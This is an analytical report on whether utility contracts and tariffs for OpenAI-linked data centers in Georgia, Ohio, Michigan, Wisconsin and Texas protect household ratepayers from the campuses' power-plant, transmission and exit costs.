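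OpenAI calls the campus Project Camellia. It would cover about 1,400 acres in Effingham County, near Savannah, and Georgia Power would deliver 3.2 gigawatts to it in phases between 2028 and 2032. Shober attributes the usual cost figure, $20 billion, to OpenAI in *Will the New OpenAI Data Center Raise Georgia Power Bills?* Shober is research director of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE), an advocacy group among the project's main critics. At the end of August, the county still had to review the site plans, according to Bryan County News' *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved, plus final DRI report released* (2026).

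On 22 July 2026, OpenAI promised that "electricity rates will not go up for residents because of this project". Like its January promise, this one is about other customers' bills. OpenAI said that under the Georgia commission's rules, the costs of serving the campus "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers". It also said it was still working out the project's financing and operating model, which could affect whether the Compact covers the site.

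### Georgia's rule for very large customers

Georgia Power (2024) asked the commission to change its rules for new customers that expect to draw 100 megawatts or more at one site. It argued that serving these customers requires large investments up front, and that they might never arrive or might leave before paying for those investments. The commission approved the changes unanimously in January 2025.

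Georgia Power can now choose to require such a customer to pay a minimum bill, sign a longer contract and post security. It can also choose to charge a departing customer for the lines and power plants it built or prepared for that customer. The utility told the commission in its cover letter that departing customers "will be required to pay" these costs, but the rule's wording is that they "may be required by the Company" to pay.

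The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations* requires that, when Georgia Power uses its discretion, it protect existing customers from "any of the costs" that these large new customers cause.

A second order, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025), explains the minimum bill. The customer pays the minimum or its bill at ordinary tariff rates, whichever is higher. For example, if the minimum is $60 million a month, a campus that would owe $70 million at ordinary rates pays $70 million. If it halves its use and its ordinary bill falls to $35 million, it pays $60 million.

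Ordinary rates roughly reflect embedded cost and the minimum is meant to reflect incremental cost, so this arrangement comes close to charging the higher of the two, which is the best rule for households. But after a customer signs, the commission can change only the ordinary rates, so the customer's minimum bill stays the same even if a new power plant goes over budget.

The commission's staff found the approach reasonable in concept, but Georgia Power hadn't given them a calculation they could repeat. They reserved the right to object to the amount in any particular contract.

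A contract can take effect without a commission vote, even if the commission's staff object. Georgia Power must file each contract at least 30 days before signing it, and if the staff don't object within 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If they do object, it still goes through unless the commission acts within another 30 days.

### Can the costs be passed on?

OpenAI says that costs "cannot be passed on", which describes the rule's aim better than its effect. The rule governs how Georgia Power writes its contracts. The commission divides the cost of plants among customers in later rate cases, and neither order forbids it to charge households for a plant that the utility built for a data center.

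State law also makes it hard to keep an unneeded plant out of the rate base. Two nonprofits, Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface Energy Institute (2025), explained in a legal brief that once the commission has certified a plant, it can exclude the certified construction costs only for fraud, concealment, failure to disclose a material fact, imprudence or criminal misconduct. A lack of customers is not one of these grounds, so the cost stays in the rate base even if the data centers don't come.

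The brief also notes that the commission ordered protection from "any of the costs", while Georgia Power described the order as protecting customers from "incremental costs". The difference could matter for fuel. Data centers run day and night, which can force a utility to use its more expensive plants more often and raise the cost of fuel for everyone. The commission's staff confirmed at a hearing in December 2025 that the new contracts don't account for this.

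The most serious gap is in the terms for customers who leave early. The April 2025 order describes a departing customer as owing the minimum bill for every remaining period of its contract. But testimony at the December hearing showed that the contracts Georgia Power had signed were weaker, allowing a customer to leave with about two years' notice and then pay the minimum for two more years.

If OpenAI had a 25-year contract with the same exit terms, it could give notice after five years, leave after seven and stop paying after nine, which would leave 16 years of minimum bills unpaid. OpenAI's terms may be stricter, since the testimony was about earlier contracts.

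### The August review

Georgia Power filed the OpenAI contract on 15 July, which gave the staff until 14 August to object. The day before that deadline, both Democrats on the five-member commission raised concerns at a committee meeting (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*). Alicia Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County, said a customer needing this much energy should expect "an equal amount of rigor and scrutiny". Peter Hubbard urged the staff to object. Johnson and Hubbard had won their seats in 2025, when voters were angry about a series of rate increases.

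Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, told the meeting that his staff would object unless Georgia Power agreed to changes. This would have been the staff's first objection under the rule. Georgia Power agreed the same day to treat the contract as if it had been filed on 27 July, which moved the deadline to 26 August, according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026).

The advocacy groups NRDC, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and SACE wanted more than a delay. In a joint letter (NRDC, 2026), they asked the staff to object and listed the terms they wanted. The table compares their main requests with what is public about the contract.

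| Term | What the groups asked for | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 20 years | Georgia Power refers to a "25-year agreement" |
| Minimum bill | Based on at least 80% of reserved power | Amount secret |
| Leaving early | All remaining minimum charges | Secret |
| Security | Cash or an irrevocable letter of credit | "Financial assurances", with no form or amount |
| Reducing reserved power | The customer pays for any reduction | Secret |
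| Approval | A commission vote on the largest contracts | Staff review, no vote |
| Disclosure | Main terms published in full | A summary |

The staff and Georgia Power reached an agreement about an hour before the new deadline. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) published it as a joint statement in which the staff said they did not object to the contract, and this was enough for approval. The next day, Georgia Power submitted the signed contract for 3,210 megawatts in its *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026).

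Johnson and Georgia Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, supported the outcome. The group told The Current GA that the deal "might represent the cutting edge of data center regulation", provided future commissioners enforce it (*PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI*, 2026).

### What happens if a data center leaves early?

Georgia Power's main concession was about early departures. If a data center ends its contract early, the utility will not ask customers below 100 megawatts to cover the resulting shortfall. These customers include homes, shops and most factories. The promise applies to all the data center contracts approved under the rule, and the joint statement defines the shortfall for the whole group:

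1. Add up the forecast incremental cost of serving all these data centers over the original terms of their contracts.
2. Subtract what they have paid and are expected to pay.
3. Subtract exit payments, other net benefits from the data centers, and whatever Georgia Power saves or earns by putting the abandoned capacity to other uses.

Suppose two data centers each cost $10 billion to serve. One stays and pays $12 billion. The other pays $3 billion before leaving and owes a $1 billion exit fee. Georgia Power recovers another $3 billion by serving new customers with the spare capacity. That gives it $19 billion to cover $20 billion of costs, and it can't charge households for the missing $1 billion.

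Households are still worse off in this example. The departing data center left a $3 billion gap, and the other data center's extra payments covered $2 billion of it. Without the departure, that $2 billion could have lowered everyone's bills.

The promise is also based on forecast costs, so the calculation leaves out any cost overruns on the plants. It ends with the original contract term, while gas plants can stay on customers' bills for 45 years. If Georgia Power wrote off a plant's cost evenly over that time, 44% would remain after a 25-year contract.

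The promise also binds Georgia Power but not the commission, which can still decide "if, and how" the utility recovers any remaining shortfall. The joint statement mentions charging other large customers as one possibility. When the commission approved new power plants in December 2025, its chairman, Jason Shaw, said that data centers "or, if necessary, Georgia Power itself" would pay for them. If a future commission kept to that position, the utility's shareholders would bear the loss.

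Even so, this is an improvement on the rule, because Georgia Power, which would normally ask for the money, has told its regulator in writing that it won't.

### The promise of $15 a month

Georgia Power argues that data centers will lower household bills. Its chief executive, Kim Greene, said that data centers "are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less" (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*). The utility expects all its large-load contracts together, including OpenAI's, to bring in an extra $950 million a year (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*).

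In the joint statement, Georgia Power committed to at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on rates from 2029 to 2031 for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, up from the $8.50 it had previously promised. At Georgia's average residential price in 2024, such a home paid about $141 a month, so $15 would be about 11% of its bill.

When Georgia Power proposes its rates, it will assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers, which leaves less to collect from everyone else. If the data centers pay less than that, the company presumably bears the difference until the commission next resets rates.

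Downward pressure means that a household's bill will be $15 lower than it would otherwise have been, but the bill can still rise. If storm repairs and new plants add $25, the household pays $10 more. In November 2025, the commission's analysts warned that the utility's full building plan could add $20 or more to monthly bills, according to AJC's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025). The $15 and the $20 come from different calculations, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the change in a household's bill.

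The increase from $8.50 to $15 also applies only to the extent that Georgia Power wins approval for enough large contracts, including future ones, to cover the generating capacity that the commission certified in December 2025. OpenAI's contract alone can't meet this condition. Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told Kann and Swartz that the joint statement is "full of 'ifs'".

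Georgia Power's record on such promises is another reason for caution. In 2024 the commission ordered it to ensure at least $2.89 a month of downward pressure for 2026 to 2028. According to the nonprofits' December brief, the utility conceded that it didn't "have the calculation" of any benefit to homes. Georgia Power said that other cost pressures had more than offset the gains from large customers. That may be true, but nobody could check it because the utility didn't release the details of those pressures.

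The brief also warned that a promise to file a rate case in a certain way doesn't oblige Georgia Power to defend that filing later. The utility once agreed to "propose and support" energy savings of 0.75% of its annual sales. It later backed a settlement for 0.51% and argued that this was consistent with its promise.

### Cutting the campus's power by 1,000 megawatts

According to Georgia Power (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let the utility cut deliveries to the campus by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. The largest cut would be nearly a third of the campus's power and would leave about 2,200 megawatts.

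This could save a lot of money because a utility builds enough plants to meet its highest demand, which may last only a few hours. If Georgia Power can count on a cut of 1,000 megawatts in those hours, it needs about that much less capacity. At the earlier illustrative cost of $250 a year per kilowatt, it would save $250 million a year.

The saving depends on Georgia Power building less. The utility says it will need fewer new plants "to serve future growth". But the commission had already approved 9,885 megawatts of new supply, and Georgia Power's forecast at the time assumed no flexibility from large customers before 2045, according to the December brief. Unless the utility cancels some of that supply, the savings will have to come from plants it hasn't yet proposed. They will also come gradually, because the utility can't cut 1,000 megawatts from a campus that is drawing only 600.

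It is unclear who will benefit from the savings, because Georgia Power hasn't said how often or for how long it can cut the campus's power, or what OpenAI receives in return. For example, if OpenAI saved the system $250 million a year and got a $150 million discount, other customers would keep $100 million. A discount would be reasonable, since idle computers cost OpenAI money. The December 2025 settlement on new power plants required Georgia Power to discuss "cost saving opportunities resulting from flexibility" with large customers, as quoted in Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*.

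### New gas plants and Plant McIntosh

About 80% of the 9,885 megawatts will serve large new customers such as data centers, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026). The staff's analysts had recommended approving only about a third of the plants and batteries, because Georgia Power had signed contracts for only a fraction of the demand and they considered the rest speculative. The staff then settled with Georgia Power, and the commission approved everything.

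OpenAI's contract somewhat weakens the analysts' objection. The campus's 3,210 megawatts equal about 40% of the supply meant for large customers. If Georgia Power was going to build these plants anyway, households are better off with a customer under contract to pay for them.

One of the disputed projects is in Effingham County, where Georgia Power has proposed expanding Plant McIntosh in Rincon and could add two combined-cycle units, according to Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion* (2026). A combined-cycle unit burns gas in a turbine and uses the waste heat to generate more electricity. Lucy Metz, an expert witness for the Sierra Club and SACE, testified that one of the units, McIntosh Unit 12, had the highest cost she had seen for a plant of this type in the United States. The commission's staff also ranked the McIntosh project last on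 their list. The two nonprofits wanted it canceled first if demand fell short.

Shober explains how plants like this could raise household bills even though a new campus reduces households' share of the total cost. Georgia Power's last full rate case, in 2022, assigned households about half the cost of its power plants, based on a peak demand of about 16 gigawatts. If OpenAI adds 3.2 gigawatts and household demand stays the same, households' share falls to about 42%. But she writes that new plants cost about twice as much as older ones, which would raise the total.

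To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose existing plants cost $100 a year per kilowatt of peak demand and new ones cost $200.

| | Before the campus | After, average pricing | After, campus pays for its plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of plants per year | $1,600 million | $2,240 million | $2,240 million |
| Campus pays | None | $373 million | $640 million |
| Homes pay | $800 million | $933 million | $800 million |

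Under average pricing, homes pay $133 million a year more. If the minimum bill makes the campus pay the full $640 million, and the commission credits that revenue fairly to the other customers, homes pay the same as before. The minimum bill can solve the problem Shober describes, but only if Georgia Power sets it high enough. She acknowledges that the answer depends on how much data centers pay, "which is a secret".

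NRDC says in its letter that the current method could assign households about half the cost of new generation for the campus. That seems to be their share from before OpenAI arrived, and Shober's 42% is a better estimate. NRDC also warns that new gas plants may need an expensive pipeline expansion, and asks the commission to decide in public how much of these costs other customers should pay.

### What remains secret

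Georgia Power filed the signed contract as a trade secret "in its entirety". In November 2025, the utility had refused to show another large contract to lawyers for the two nonprofits. They reported that it withheld such contracts even from parties who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Georgia Power's attorney replied that customers negotiate these contracts individually and that the contracts contain competitive information.

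Keeping the price confidential is defensible, because the next developer would probably demand the same deal. Hiding the contract length, the exit fee and the formula for financial security is harder to justify, because AEP Ohio and Dominion publish those terms in their tariffs and developers still sign up.

The August agreement made the process somewhat more open. Georgia Power agreed to publish a summary of OpenAI's contract within ten days, and a summary of every later contract when it files that contract for review. It will also report publicly twice a year on how its data center customers are performing as a group, and tell the commission within 15 days if one of them gives notice to leave. However, the joint statement doesn't list what a summary must contain. Households would learn little about their risk from a summary that left out the exit terms.

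Shober thought the agreement left the main questions open. In a statement published in Winckler's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, she asked how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers, and what protects customers if OpenAI leaves or needs less power and the utility can't find a replacement. Hannah Baker of the Sierra Club said commissioners should have a say in future contracts.

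In September, more than two weeks after the contract took effect, residents could question the commissioners in person at the commission's first meeting outside Atlanta in nearly 20 years. The Effingham Herald's *Georgia PSC Takes Questions on OpenAI's Effingham Data Center* (2026) reports that Raymond Carver, who lives in the county, asked about regulating the potential impacts of OpenAI as a large customer.

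OpenAI has promised a public audit by an independent firm every year to help ensure that the project meets its commitments. An auditor with access to the contract could confirm that OpenAI had paid its bills and posted its security. To test the promise that residents' rates won't rise because of the project, the auditor would also need Georgia Power's cost data and an estimate of what rates would have been without the campus. OpenAI hasn't said whether the auditor will have either.

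### What the 2028 rate case will decide

The commission has frozen Georgia Power's base rates through 2028. The utility must file its next base rate case on 1 July 2028, and the new rates will apply from 2029 to 2031. The commission will then decide how much of the new plants' cost to include in rates, how to divide it among homes, businesses and data centers, and how to credit the revenue from large customers.

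The $15 promise expires at the end of 2031, but Georgia Power won't deliver the campus's full power until 2032. Households will therefore depend on later rate cases for most of the time the campus runs at full size.

Different commissioners will make these decisions. After the November 2026 elections, the commission will have a Democratic majority for the first time in 30 years, and the new regulators plan to challenge Georgia Power's expansion of gas plants, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas…*. They will find it difficult to keep the cost of a certified plant out of the rate base, but they can still raise large customers' ordinary rates. The 2025 order requires every new large contract to pass such increases on to the customer, so OpenAI would owe the higher rates for as long as it remained a customer.

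## How are costs divided at campuses that OpenAI's partners own?

In Georgia, OpenAI signed the utility contract itself. At most of its other sites, a partner is the utility's customer and OpenAI pays the partner. Whether households there are protected from the data centers' costs depends on the partner's contract with the utility and its ability to pay. The arrangements in Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin differ considerably.

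| Site | Utility | Utility's customer | What the state commission did | Main dispute or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, Ohio | AEP Ohio | SB Energy | Approved a general data center tariff in 2025 | Who pays for grid work if construction stops |
| Saline Township, Michigan | DTE Energy | An Oracle subsidiary | Approved two contracts without a full hearing | Whether the law allowed that |
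| Port Washington, Wisconsin | We Energies | An Oracle subsidiary | Rewrote the utility's proposed tariff | New power plants, security and a power line |

### Ohio: OpenAI as a tenant

OpenAI announced on 17 August that SB Energy, a SoftBank Group company, will build, own and operate the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County. OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. OpenAI's Compact does not cover PORTS-Pike because it applies only to campuses that OpenAI owns and operates.

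OpenAI has promised that SB Energy will pay the full cost of any new transmission lines and grid upgrades the data center needs, and that ratepayers in Ohio and the wider region will pay none of it. This is firmer than OpenAI's offer to pay "project-specific" costs, because it clearly includes new lines. However, the promise is a statement on OpenAI's website, and households can't hold SB Energy to it.

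SB Energy and SoftBank plan to invest $4.2 billion in the regional grid through a partnership with AEP Ohio, according to StorageReview. If they pay for the lines as they are built, nobody else has to cover the cost later. If AEP pays instead, it might recover the $4.2 billion evenly over 40 years, plus a return. SB Energy would then have paid off $1.26 billion of the cost by the end of a 12-year contract, the longest that AEP Ohio's data center tariff requires. Recovering the other $2.94 billion would depend on SB Energy staying or on someone else needing the lines. OpenAI's lease lasts longer than 12 years, but half the cost would remain even after 20.

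OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely using AEP's existing equipment. If the existing lines have spare capacity, this phase could help AEP Ohio's other customers, because SB Energy would share the cost of those lines. OpenAI says that later phases will require new power plants, which implies that the first will rely mostly on plants already supplying the regional market. But a large new buyer can raise electricity prices in that market even if SB Energy pays its bills in full.

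For the later phases, SB Energy plans about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired plants, according to Converge Digest. AEP Ohio would not own these plants, so their cost should stay out of its rate base. If the campus failed, SB Energy and its lenders would take the loss on the plants. Households might gain, because the finished plants would probably sell their power to the market if they had no campus to supply. The power lines are a bigger risk for other customers than the plants are.

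OpenAI will start paying rent only as completed capacity becomes available, and SB Energy has to finance the construction until then. This is a fairly normal way to rent a building, and it makes sense for SB Energy to bear the cost of its own delays because it controls the construction. OpenAI says it will pay the rent from revenue and money from investors.

But the campus exists because OpenAI wants the computing power. If the project stopped after AEP Ohio had spent $1 billion on lines for a later phase, OpenAI would owe no rent for the unfinished capacity under the announced terms. AEP Ohio could claim whatever its agreements with SB Energy allow, but it would have no obvious claim on OpenAI. At a campus covered by the Compact, OpenAI would have promised security against this kind of loss.

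Besides investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, Nvidia is backing the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* describes this support as "residual value guaranties" capped at $105 billion. In such a guarantee, the guarantor usually promises an owner or lender that a property will be worth at least a stated amount. If the guaranteed value is $6 billion and the property sells for $4 billion after the tenant leaves, the guarantor pays the $2 billion difference.

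That payment would normally go to the owner or its lenders, so AEP Ohio would benefit only indirectly, if the payment left SB Energy better able to pay its electricity charges. OpenAI mentions no credit support for the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times report that the whole campus could cost as much as $500 billion. A collapse in demand for AI would hurt Nvidia and the tenant at the same time.

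AEP Ohio's own security therefore still matters, however large Nvidia's guarantee is. If SB Energy takes service under the data center tariff, at least the rules for that security are public.

### Michigan: two contracts and no hearing

In Saline Township, where Related Digital is developing a campus with Oracle and OpenAI, DTE Energy's customer is Green Chile Ventures. This company is a subsidiary of Oracle, according to Dorsey (2026) in *Mich. AG Fights Approval Of DTE-Oracle Data Center Plan*. It matters a lot whether Oracle guarantees its subsidiary's debts. DTE redacted so much of the published contracts that outsiders can't check the collateral or the exit fee.

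The Michigan Public Service Commission approved the two contracts, for 1.4 gigawatts, on 18 December 2025. It did so ex parte, without a contested case in which other parties could have demanded documents, filed testimony or questioned DTE's witnesses. The commission had received more than 5,500 public comments, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE’s Application* (2025). Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents utility customers before the commission, had asked for a contested case.

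The approval came with conditions, which DTE had 30 days to accept. One required DTE to state in writing that its existing customers would not subsidize the cost of serving the data center. Nessel accused DTE of altering the wording and failing to meet even "that low bar", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan AG wants reconsideration of DTE plan to power Saline data center* (2026). The commission accepted DTE's version.

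Even DTE's full agreement might not have settled much, because "subsidize" can mean several things. A utility that uses average cost could truthfully say that nobody subsidizes a campus, even if the campus pays less than half the cost of the new plants it requires. To protect households, the condition would need to specify how to calculate the cost and who pays for any shortfall.

A commission spokesperson defended the order, saying it contains "the strongest consumer protections for a data center power contract in the country" (Davidson 2026). This may be true, but the exit fee is secret, so outsiders can't compare it with public fees in other contracts.

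#### What the attorney general is asking the court to do

Nessel and a coalition of environmental and consumer groups petitioned the commission for a rehearing in January 2026. In February, Nessel asked the commission to reopen the case because DTE had changed its wording. The commission refused all her requests for a contested case, and she went to the Michigan Court of Appeals on 17 April.

In her brief of 6 August, Michigan Attorney General Nessel asks the court to invalidate the commission's approval of the contracts and send them back for a full hearing. In her summary, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026), she argues that the commission misread a narrow exemption in state law that lets it skip the contested case. Her main evidence is that DTE's own filings projected a higher cost of service for certain customers. She doesn't identify these customers in the summary. The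 commission's decision looks much worse if they are households than if they are other very large users.

She also argues that DTE left out transmission investment costs and the modeling that large investment proposals normally include, and that the commission ignored its own recent standards for data center contracts. By her account, the commission had previously refused ex parte approval for a comparable request that involved less money.

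These are one side's arguments, and a hearing might have shown that the contracts protect customers well. The commission would normally hold a hearing to check this. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it orders a hearing, DTE may already have spent money on the campus, which would make the contracts harder to change.

A ruling could matter beyond Saline Township. In November, Nessel asked for a rehearing of the commission's approval of DTE's contracts for a Google data center in Van Buren Township, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026).

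#### What the batteries can't do

OpenAI says DTE will supply the Saline campus from existing resources and a new battery that the project pays for. Mathews (2026) reports in *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts* that in February DTE had six further contracts, also heavily redacted, before the commission for three battery storage facilities. Nessel asked for a contested case on those too.

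A battery can carry some of the campus's load through a few hours of high demand, which may spare DTE from building a power plant. But a battery only stores electricity, so DTE would still have to generate or buy all the electricity the campus uses. A 1.4-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use about 12.3 billion kilowatt-hours.

As in Georgia, this could raise the cost of fuel for everyone. If other customers buy 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year and the price of fuel in their rates rises by a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, they would pay $40 million more a year, or about $11 for an average American home. Few households would notice the increase, and none could trace it to the campus. A contract could require the campus to pay the difference, but only people who have seen the unredacted text know whether this one does.

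### Wisconsin: who pays for the new power plants?

We Energies, Wisconsin's largest shareholder-owned utility, applied for a tariff for very large customers in March 2025, and the state's commission voted on it on 24 April 2026. The tariff applies to the Port Washington campus, which Oracle, Vantage and OpenAI are developing, and to Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant. The two campuses could double We Energies' demand by 2030, and the company is preparing to spend $19.3 billion on new generation, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

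State law gave the commission a strong reason to change the proposal. The commission may approve this kind of rate only if it finds that the rate will not harm the utility's shareholders or its other customers, as the environmental group Clean Wisconsin (2026) notes in a filing. The commission acknowledged that no historical data showed how customers of this size affect other customers' rates.

We Energies proposed two linked rates. One charges a data center directly for costs such as energy purchases, its own substation and transmission service. The other covers "bespoke resources", which are new power plants that the utility builds or buys for the data center. The dispute was mostly about the second rate, which offered data centers two options.

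Under the "full-benefits" option, the data center would pay the whole cost of a new plant and receive the benefits, such as income from selling surplus power. Under the "capacity-only" option, it would pay 75% of the construction cost, and the utility's other customers would pay the remaining 25% and all fuel costs, according to WisPolitics.

Under the second option, the other customers would presumably have received the plant's electricity, which makes the option less outrageous than it sounds. For example, if a plant's construction costs $100 million a year to recover, the other customers would pay $25 million of that. If they also pay $60 million for fuel and receive electricity worth $100 million, they come out $15 million ahead. If the plant runs much less the following year, and they pay $20 million for fuel and receive electricity worth $25 million, they lose $20 million. Households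 would therefore have taken on the financial risk of power plants that the utility chose to suit a data center.

The commission removed the capacity-only option. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins objected that other customers could be "on the hook for 25% of something they may not need". The main changes, from WisPolitics and the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026), were these:

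| Term | We Energies' proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data center's share of new plants | 100% or 75% | 100% |
| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Minimum size | 500 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Security | The utility could waive it | Required below an A- credit rating |
| Transmission | No minimum charge | Charge for projected or actual use, whichever is higher |

OpenAI wrote in January that its partners in Wisconsin were underwriting "100% of the power infrastructure investment" through a dedicated rate. At that time, We Energies' pending proposal also included the 75% option, so OpenAI's description matched only one of the two options. It became the general rule only because the commission removed the 75% option.

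We Energies, which now calls the tariff its Customer Protection Plan, said on the day of the vote that the plan shifts no data center costs to anyone else. Microsoft also welcomed the decision. But the tariff protects customers only if the contracts written under it follow its terms, and Kiefer (2026) reports that the contract Microsoft and We Energies signed in July contains a provision about data center power plants that the commission had previously rejected.

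#### After 15 years, and before the plants are needed

Even when a data center has a 100% share of a plant, the plant can outlast the contract. If We Energies spends $1 billion on a plant and writes it off evenly over 40 years, $625 million is left after 15 years. The data center may then renew, or the plant's costs may pass to the utility's other customers. The commission decided that if they do pass to those customers, We Energies would earn a lower return on equity from them. If the overall return fell from 10% to 8%, they would pay $50 million in the first year instead of $62.5 million, on top of the plant's depreciation and running costs. They would still be paying for a plant they hadn't asked for, but the lower return would reduce their bill and give We Energies some reason to keep the data center as a customer.

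Critics also worry that We Energies and other utilities will build more than the state needs. *Data center boom revives debate over how to plan Wisconsin’s energy future* (Kiefer, 2026) explains that in 1998 Wisconsin abolished its system of long-term planning by regulators, and that the commission now reviews projects individually. Regulators say the law limits their ability to compare competing proposals or judge several big projects together. Each of five new plants might look necessary on its own, even if four would be enough.

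In October, We Energies proposed letting Oracle use power from the Point Beach nuclear plant, which the utility estimated could save other customers millions of dollars in fuel costs (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*). If other customers rely on some of that power today, the saving depends on the cost of replacing it.

### Oracle's credit rating

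Paying 100% of a power plant's cost takes decades, so the commission also tightened the rules on financial security. A data center customer rated below A- by S&P, or the equivalent by Moody's, must post cash or a letter of credit. We Energies can't waive the requirement. Oracle was rated BBB at the time, two notches below the cutoff.

Oracle said this rule could cost it more than $100 million a year. Julia Robin, an Oracle vice president, called it possibly the strictest of its kind she had seen and said only a handful of companies worldwide could meet it. She objected in particular to security equal to the power plants' net book value, the part of their cost that the utility has not yet written off.

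This formula protects other customers very well because the security matches the unpaid cost of the plants for as long as the contract lasts. Ohio's formula can require security well below that cost.

Oracle offered a $700 million letter of credit, or 10% of the requirement, according to Kaeding (2026) in *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*. The full requirement would therefore be about $7 billion, or about $5.4 million per megawatt for a first phase of 1.3 gigawatts. Dominion's tariff in Virginia requires $1.5 million per megawatt before any discount.

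The annual cost looks more manageable. If $7 billion of security costs $100 million a year, Oracle is paying about 1.4% for it. That adds roughly 0.9 cents to each kilowatt-hour, assuming 1.3 gigawatts runs at full power all year. The expense probably wouldn't make a $15 billion campus unviable.

In June, We Energies, Vantage and the developer Cloverleaf asked the commission to relax the rule and to let Oracle's subsidiary rely on a guarantee from Oracle, which has about $40 billion in cash. Clean Wisconsin replied that Oracle's shares had fallen sharply the day after the request and that its free cash flow in the last fiscal year was minus $23.7 billion. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents Wisconsin ratepayers, noted that Ohio and Indiana also use an A- threshold, but Robin said those states demand less security from companies that fall below it.

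The commission declined in July to reopen the case. Oracle had also sued but dropped the suit on 17 August, as Kiefer (2026) reports in *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*. By then S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

OpenAI's finances affect what We Energies' customer has to pay, even though OpenAI isn't that customer. Kiefer attributes Oracle's credit rating largely to its heavy borrowing for AI and its business relationship with OpenAI. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI, they would probably trust Oracle less, which is a good reason to prefer a bank's letter of credit to Oracle's own guarantee.

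The rule still leaves a risk, because a company rated A- or higher posts no collateral, and a downgrade can come too late. An expert for the Citizens Utility Board pointed out that the energy company Enron had an investment-grade rating four days before it filed for bankruptcy protection.

Scott Lauber, the chief executive of We Energies' parent company, told investors there were "a lot of opportunities for that site" if Oracle left. He said he had no sign it would, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center* (2026). The utility was talking to at least two other data center operators, but about far smaller projects, so it could need several such projects to replace 1.3 gigawatts.

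### The power line to Port Washington

The tariff is much weaker on transmission, largely because the state commission doesn't control those rates. The American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin, wants to build a new line and five substations to serve the Port Washington campus. A notice from the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (2026) put the cost at $1.36 billion to $1.64 billion, depending on the route.

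The commission can't make ATC charge that cost to Oracle, Vantage or OpenAI. Only FERC could change the billing rules to fully shield other customers, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). Under the federal formula, ATC spreads its costs among the utilities that use its network, and those utilities pass the costs on to their customers. A data center pays nothing until it starts drawing power.

For a year or more, other customers therefore pay for lines that serve no one yet. Commission staff estimated that We Energies' customers would pay between $112 million and $117 million more for transmission by 2028, according to WisBusiness's *Data center critics alarmed by ATC’s plans*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with We Energies' statement that no costs will shift.

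The tariff's minimum transmission charge is a partial remedy because it makes a connected data center pay for its projected use even if it uses less. But the charge can't recover money before the campus opens, and Hawkins noted that it doesn't help customers of other utilities that share ATC's costs. He called it a "very minimal step in the right direction". The commission rejected a stricter version that would have charged data centers for their full planned load immediately, because it might have intruded on federal authority.

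ATC and We Energies have since asked state and federal regulators to approve a separate minimum-charge agreement with Microsoft. By August they had not requested one for Port Washington, but Wisconsin Public Radio reports that ATC plans more, including one there.

The line is also behind schedule. In August the commission ordered ATC to resubmit its application after months of design changes, and ATC filed a revised version in September, according to Kiefer (2026) in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*. ATC had wanted the line ready by December 2027, and the Citizens Utility Board worried that ATC might still try to meet that date by paying double or triple overtime. Rushing to serve the data center would raise the line's cost, and the federal formula would spread the increase among everyone.

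### A Texas campus with its own power plants

A campus can avoid many of these disputes by generating its own electricity. SB Energy plans to fund and build generation and storage to supply most of the power for a campus it is developing with OpenAI in Milam County, Texas. If it does, their cost won't enter a utility's rate base, and the campus may need much smaller connections to the grid.

The campus will still need some grid power because its own plants will supply most, but not all, of its electricity and will sometimes break down. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus normally takes 200 megawatts from the grid but has the right to take the whole gigawatt in an emergency. Somebody has to maintain enough lines and power plants to supply the full amount. At $10 per kilowatt per month, the campus would pay $24 million a year for 200 megawatts or $120 million for the full gigawatt. If it pays only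 the smaller sum, other customers may cover much of the cost of its backup. It can avoid this by paying to reserve the full gigawatt, installing its own spare generators, or switching off computers when its plants fail.

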